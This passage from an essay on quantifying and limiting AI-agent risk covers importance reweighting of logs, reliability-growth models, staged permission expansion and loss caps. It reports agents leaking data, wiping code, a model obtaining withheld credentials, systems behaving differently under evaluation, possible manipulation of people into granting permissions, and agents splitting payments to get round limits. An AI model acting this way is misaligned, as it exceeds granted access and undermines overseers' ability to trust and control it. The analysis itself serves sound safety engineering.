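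Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, applies this to AI agents. Companies are adding agents to systems that were already complex, and agents act quickly and sometimes unpredictably, so Jackson thinks we should expect "normal AI accidents". *The Law of Stop* also recommends treating failure in agentic AI as normal. The comparison is plausible, but the incidents Jackson lists, such as agents that leaked information or wiped a company's code, do not test it, because many of them could have resulted from one bad action and one missing safeguard.

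Perrow's theory also has critics. Researchers at Berkeley, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which are complex and tightly coupled but have few serious accidents. They credited the low accident rate to training, backup systems and the freedom of junior staff to stop an operation. Scott Sagan then examined the safety record of American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) and found so many near misses that much of the good record seemed due to luck. The sociologist Andrew Hopkins objected that Perrow's terms are too vague to measure and that the theory explains only a few accidents. Perrow did not count the Challenger disaster as a normal accident, because engineers already knew about the problem with the part that failed.

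An "inevitable" accident can also be rare. A combination of failures that causes a disaster once in 10,000 years is inevitable if the system runs for long enough, so the theory cannot replace an estimate of the rate. Its main lesson for estimation is that companies need records of the whole system, as the overlapping weaknesses at Davis-Besse also showed.

Companies can also loosen the coupling to protect themselves against combinations that nobody has identified. If an agent's deletions took effect only after 24 hours, people would have a day to notice that something had gone wrong, whatever the cause.

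## Applying an estimate to a more capable agent

A 24-hour delay on deletions protects a company even if the company has misjudged how often its agents delete the wrong thing. An estimate of that risk can become wrong more easily, because it describes one agent in one set of circumstances, and companies keep changing both. When He and colleagues calculate the remaining risk of a robot or self-driving car, the probability of each scenario depends on both the system and its environment.

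A new model changes the system, and new tasks or tools change the environment. New permissions can also change how much harm a command does, since one that used to return an error may now delete a database. Nagaraj and Lee recommend validating an agent again whenever its model, prompt or tools change, because one change can affect the probability, severity and reach of harm at once. A new type of attack is also a reason to revise their calculation, so an estimate can become outdated even if the company has changed nothing.

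A good record can be useless as evidence of safety after such a change. The first Ariane 5 rocket broke up less than a minute after launch in 1996 because its navigation system reused Ariane 4 software that could not handle the new rocket's higher horizontal speed. In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) put the chance that this version of the control system would destroy the rocket at 100%.

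### Reweighting the old record

If only the mix of actions changes, a company can correct its old record by giving each run a weight:

new expected harm = average over old runs of harm(run) × P_new(run)/P_old(run)

This is the importance sampling formula, with the old agent in place of the deliberately reckless one. In the example below, the new agent's share of database work is ten times the old agent's.

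| Kind of run | Average loss | Old share | New share | Weight | Old contribution | New contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email | $0.10 | 90% | 60% | 0.67 | $0.09 | $0.06 |
| Payment | $2 | 9% | 30% | 3.3 | $0.18 | $0.60 |
| Database | $30 | 1% | 10% | 10 | $0.30 | $3.00 |

The expected loss per run rises from $0.57 to $3.66, and 82% of the new figure depends on the 1% of old runs that involved databases. The calculation also assumes that database runs are equally dangerous with both agents, which may be wrong if people give the new agent harder database jobs.

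The weight is undefined for an action that the old agent could never take, because P_old is zero. Suppose 1% of the new agent's actions use a payment tool that does not appear in the old logs. Then

new expected harm per action = 0.99 × average harm of familiar actions + 0.01 × average harm of payment actions

The old logs can help with the first term but set no limit on the second. If the tool can reach a $5 million account, nothing in the logs rules out an average loss of $5 million each time the agent uses the tool. Even if each action has only an independent 1% chance of using the tool, about 40% of 50-action runs will use it at least once.

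The company can at least measure the gap by averaging the weights. The average is 1 if the old record covers everything the new agent does, and here it would be about 0.99. This check doesn't help with actions that the old agent could take but very rarely did. If an action made up one in a million of the old agent's actions and makes up 1% of the new agent's, its weight is 10,000, but a log of 100,000 old actions would have only about a 10% chance of containing it.

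Reweighting also requires detailed logs. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* examines records that count failures without distinguishing false alarms from missed dangers, and finds that assessors who use them can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions even when they try to be cautious. A company that wants to reuse its logs after an upgrade should therefore record the agent's tools and permissions, and the type of each failure, from the start.

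### Repaired software and replaced software

Software engineers have long had to judge programs that keep changing. *Reliability of Module Based Software System* (2007) describes *reliability-growth models*, which engineers use to estimate how reliable a program will become and to decide where to spend time, money and staff. One of the simplest, by Jelinski and Moranda, assumes that a program starts with N faults, that each adds the same amount φ to the failure rate, and that every fix removes one:

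failure rate after i fixes = φ × (N − i)

If each of 20 faults causes a failure once in 10,000 runs, the program fails once in 500 runs at first and once in 2,000 after 15 of the faults are fixed. Engineers estimate the initial number of faults, N, and the failure rate of each fault, φ, from the times between failures, then extrapolate. Later models allow for faults of different sizes or imperfect fixes, but engineers remain cautious about such predictions. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes a standard that gives no guidance on predicting reliability from development data, such as fault-detection rates, because the available methods had not produced results "in which confidence can be placed".

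Retraining a model adjusts a huge number of parameters together, so training that corrects one behaviour can make another worse. In Anthropic's simulated security exercise, Mythos 5 was severely harmful about twice as often as the older Opus 4.8. There is no reason to assume that the failure rate falls with each new version, especially if the new version also gets new work.

*On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) analyzes complete replacements, such as a new emergency shutdown system for a nuclear plant. In one example, an assessor is 99% confident that the old system fails at most once in 1,000 demands and 90% confident that the new one is no worse. The table shows the highest expected failure probability consistent with those two beliefs.

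| Tests of the new system, all passed | Worst-case expected failure probability |
|---|---|
| 0 | 11% |
| 10 | 0.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.104% |
| 10,000 | 0.100% |

Before any tests, the result depends mostly on the assessor's doubts, because the new system might fail every time if either belief is wrong. A thousand tests remove most of that possibility. But no number of tests can bring the result below 1 in 1,000, since neither belief implies that either system is better than that. If the assessor also thought there was a 50% chance that the old system had no faults at all, 10,000 tests would bring the result down to about 1 in 27,000.

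Littlewood and colleagues also warn against taking the old system's range of plausible failure rates as the starting point for the new one. Reusing that range is optimistic even if the new system is certainly no worse. The improvement might have reduced a very high failure rate, which tests would expose, to a moderately high one, which they would miss. In one of their examples, after 100,000 passed tests, the worst-case figure is about three times what the assessor would get by reusing the old range.

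The method assumes that the new system does the same job in the same environment. It could suit a company that only replaces the model behind an invoice-checking agent, but not the more common case of a company that upgrades the model so it can give the agent harder work. The 90% confidence would also need evidence from the tasks in question, because a newer model can be safer in one situation and more dangerous in another.

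### Expanding permissions in stages

*A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (2020) proposes monitoring a system after deployment and relaxing its restrictions as confidence grows. Suppose a company expands an agent's permissions this way and accepts a 1% chance of a million-dollar loss in the first 1,000 runs at each new level. The chance of that loss can then be at most about 1 in 100,000 per run.

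If the next level is no more dangerous than the present one, the rule of three requires 300,000 clean runs before the company moves up. If the next level could multiply the chance of a severe loss by a factor g, the company must show that the present chance is g times lower than the limit:

clean runs needed = 3g / (tolerable chance per run)

| Possible increase at the next level | Clean runs needed | Time at 100,000 runs a day |
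|---|---|---|
| None | 300,000 | 3 days |
| 10 times | 3 million | 30 days |
| 43 times | 12.9 million | 4 months |
| 1,000 times | 300 million | 8 years |

The 43-fold increase is the one that a modest shift of a bell curve produced earlier. In practice nobody knows the factor, and a small doubt about it can outweigh everything else. Suppose the company has shown that the present chance is at most one in a million. It is 90% sure that the next level multiplies this by no more than 10, but otherwise the factor could be 10,000. The chance it should plan for is then

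0.9 × 1/100,000 + 0.1 × 1/100 ≈ 1/1,000

That is 100 times the limit, and nearly all of it comes from the 10% doubt. In a similar example from Strigini (2025), a 90% probability that the chance of a mishap is one in 10 million and a 10% probability that it is one in 100 also give an overall chance of about one in 1,000.

Small steps reduce the number of test runs needed. If an agent has three expansions ahead of it and each could multiply the risk by 10, moving straight to the top level would require 300 million clean runs. Going one level at a time requires 3 million before each step, or 9 million in total. But the company has accepted the risk of only 1,000 runs at the new level, and it needs 3 million there before the next step. If the true chance of a catastrophe at that level is 1 in 100,000 per run, the first would come after about 100,000 runs on average. The company would therefore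 have to do most of the runs in a test environment where the agent cannot hurt anyone, or count something harmless instead, such as dangerous attempts that a permission limit blocks.

Bishop and colleagues reduce the testing needed by using what the assessor believed beforehand. They studied fleets of self-driving cars that grow in number but keep doing the same job. If an assessor starts out 90% confident that the cars have no dangerous design fault, then after the cars drive some distance without an accident, the assessor can be 95% confident that they will drive a further three times that distance without one. Starting at 92% confidence raises this to five times the distance. Their method can also convert distance into calendar time, which is shorter when the fleet is growing. If new cars join at a steady rate, the fleet will drive the further five times the distance in only 1.45 times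 the period that has already passed.

Under the 90% assumption, 10,000 clean runs of an agent would justify 30,000 more at the same permission level. If each run at the next level could be ten times as dangerous, the same record would justify only 3,000 runs there. Even the lower number is justified only if an agent with no dangerous fault at the old level also has none at the new one.

Scaling up an earlier estimate fails when a new permission combines with existing ones to make a harm possible for the first time, because the earlier chance of that harm was zero and any multiple of zero is zero. Criminals also have little reason to attack an agent that can only read public web pages. They have more reason once it can make payments, but the earlier record contains few of their attempts. A restricted trial may also look like a test to the agent. Nagaraj and Lee warn that a system that recognises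 an evaluation may behave differently during it, so good behaviour under tight limits may not continue after the company relaxes them.

### Limiting the damage instead

A company can avoid much of this uncertainty by making large losses impossible or harder to cause. The acting agent's rare $1 million loss accounts for $200,000 of its $211,600 expected annual loss. If the company limited that loss to $10,000, the total would fall to $13,600. Even if the failure then became ten times as frequent, the total would be $31,600.

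A limit on losses also makes the shape of the tail matter much less. For the company with 100 recorded losses above $1,000, estimates for losses above $10 million differed by a factor of 40 as the exponent ranged from 0.8 to 1.2. If every loss were capped at $10,000, the average of the losses above $1,000 would be between about $2,900 and $3,900 over the same range of exponents.

Nagaraj and Lee go further and argue that, when harm is irreversible, detection cannot substitute for prevention. Their company limits the average loss over the worst 1% of sessions. Suppose an irreversible action costs at least θ and happens in a share p of sessions, where p is below 1%. Those sessions fill p/0.01 of the worst 1%, so

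average loss over the worst 1% of sessions ≥ θ × p/0.01

In the illustrative example, θ is $50,000 and p is about 0.59%, which makes the average at least $29,700, compared with the company's limit of $2,500. Monitoring and backups do not appear in the formula, so no amount of either can bring the average below the limit. The company has to withhold the permission or send the action through a separate system with its own authorisation.

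The result depends on Nagaraj and Lee's explicit axiom that human review cannot intercept the irreversible action, which leaves prevention as the only way to reduce the loss. In their own earlier simulation, however, review does stop some irreversible actions, because it blocks 90% of the harmful actions that reviewers check. Irreversible losses alone bring the average over the worst 1% to about $148,000 in their example, so review would have to stop more than 98% of them to meet the $2,500 limit, which would be difficult but not impossible.

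The theorem is therefore most convincing for damage that a single command does before anyone sees it. It is much less convincing for payments that wait for someone's approval, or for deletions that are delayed. Prevention also doesn't have to be complete to meet the financial limit. The cheapest solution in the example removes 99.1% of the irreversible actions, which would still leave about 50 irreversible events per million sessions in the worst attack scenario considered when choosing it.

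Prevention has another advantage, which matters more as models improve. Nagaraj and Lee argue that completely removing a dangerous action protects against attackers of any ability, whereas monitoring has to improve as attackers do.

### Context, affordances and permissions

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of Apollo Research, apply the same approach to the risk of losing control of AI systems. They focus on what people allow a system to do because they think researchers do not yet understand well enough how its abilities and inclinations contribute to that risk. Their proposal covers the system's *deployment context* (what it is for and where it runs), its *affordances* (the resources and opportunities to affect the world) and its *permissions* (what it may do with them). For the acting agent, access to the company's bank account is an affordance, and authority to pay invoices of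 up to $1,000 is a permission.

A company would first decide whether the agent will work in a high-stakes context, such as critical infrastructure, the military or AI research, and examine how a failure could spread to connected systems. It would then ask whether the task needs each affordance, work out every action the affordance makes possible, and grant only the permissions the task requires. Stix and colleagues do not estimate the probability of any scenario, so a company can start using their method without data on rare failures. But without an estimate, it cannot tell how much each restriction reduces the risk, or when it can reasonably remove one.

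Restrictions make agents less useful. Suppose the $10,000 limit stops the acting agent from finishing 5% of its runs, and an employee completes those 500 runs at a cost of $30 each. The limit then costs $15,000 a year and saves $198,000 in expected losses. It would cost more than it saves only if the chance of the million-dollar failure were below about 1 in 660,000 per run, and the company would need about two million runs without that failure to show this. A rough estimate is therefore enough to justify keeping the limit, but the company would need a much better one to justify removing it. If a company's agent needs the restricted permission for most of its work, the restriction could easily cost more than it saves.

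Stix and colleagues expect that economic and strategic pressure will lead to wider access for AI systems, so limits that companies adopt today may not last. They also think future systems might manipulate people into granting more permissions.

The most serious objection is that a list of forbidden actions can be incomplete, because nobody can work out every action that a command line or web browser makes possible. An agent without access to the payment system can still email an employee and ask for a transfer, and an agent barred from making a $200,000 payment can do as much damage with 200 payments of $1,000. Agents also find ways around restrictions, as Mythos Preview did when it obtained credentials that Anthropic had withheld.

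A limit on how much an agent can lose is often more reliable than a list of forbidden actions. An agent that pays invoices from a $10,000 account with no overdraft cannot spend more than $10,000 from it, whatever sequence of actions it finds. An offline backup protects the data against every command the agent could send. The damage from leaked customer records or attacks on other companies has no such limit, so the company still has to rely on restrictions that may be incomplete and estimates that may be out of date to manage those risks.
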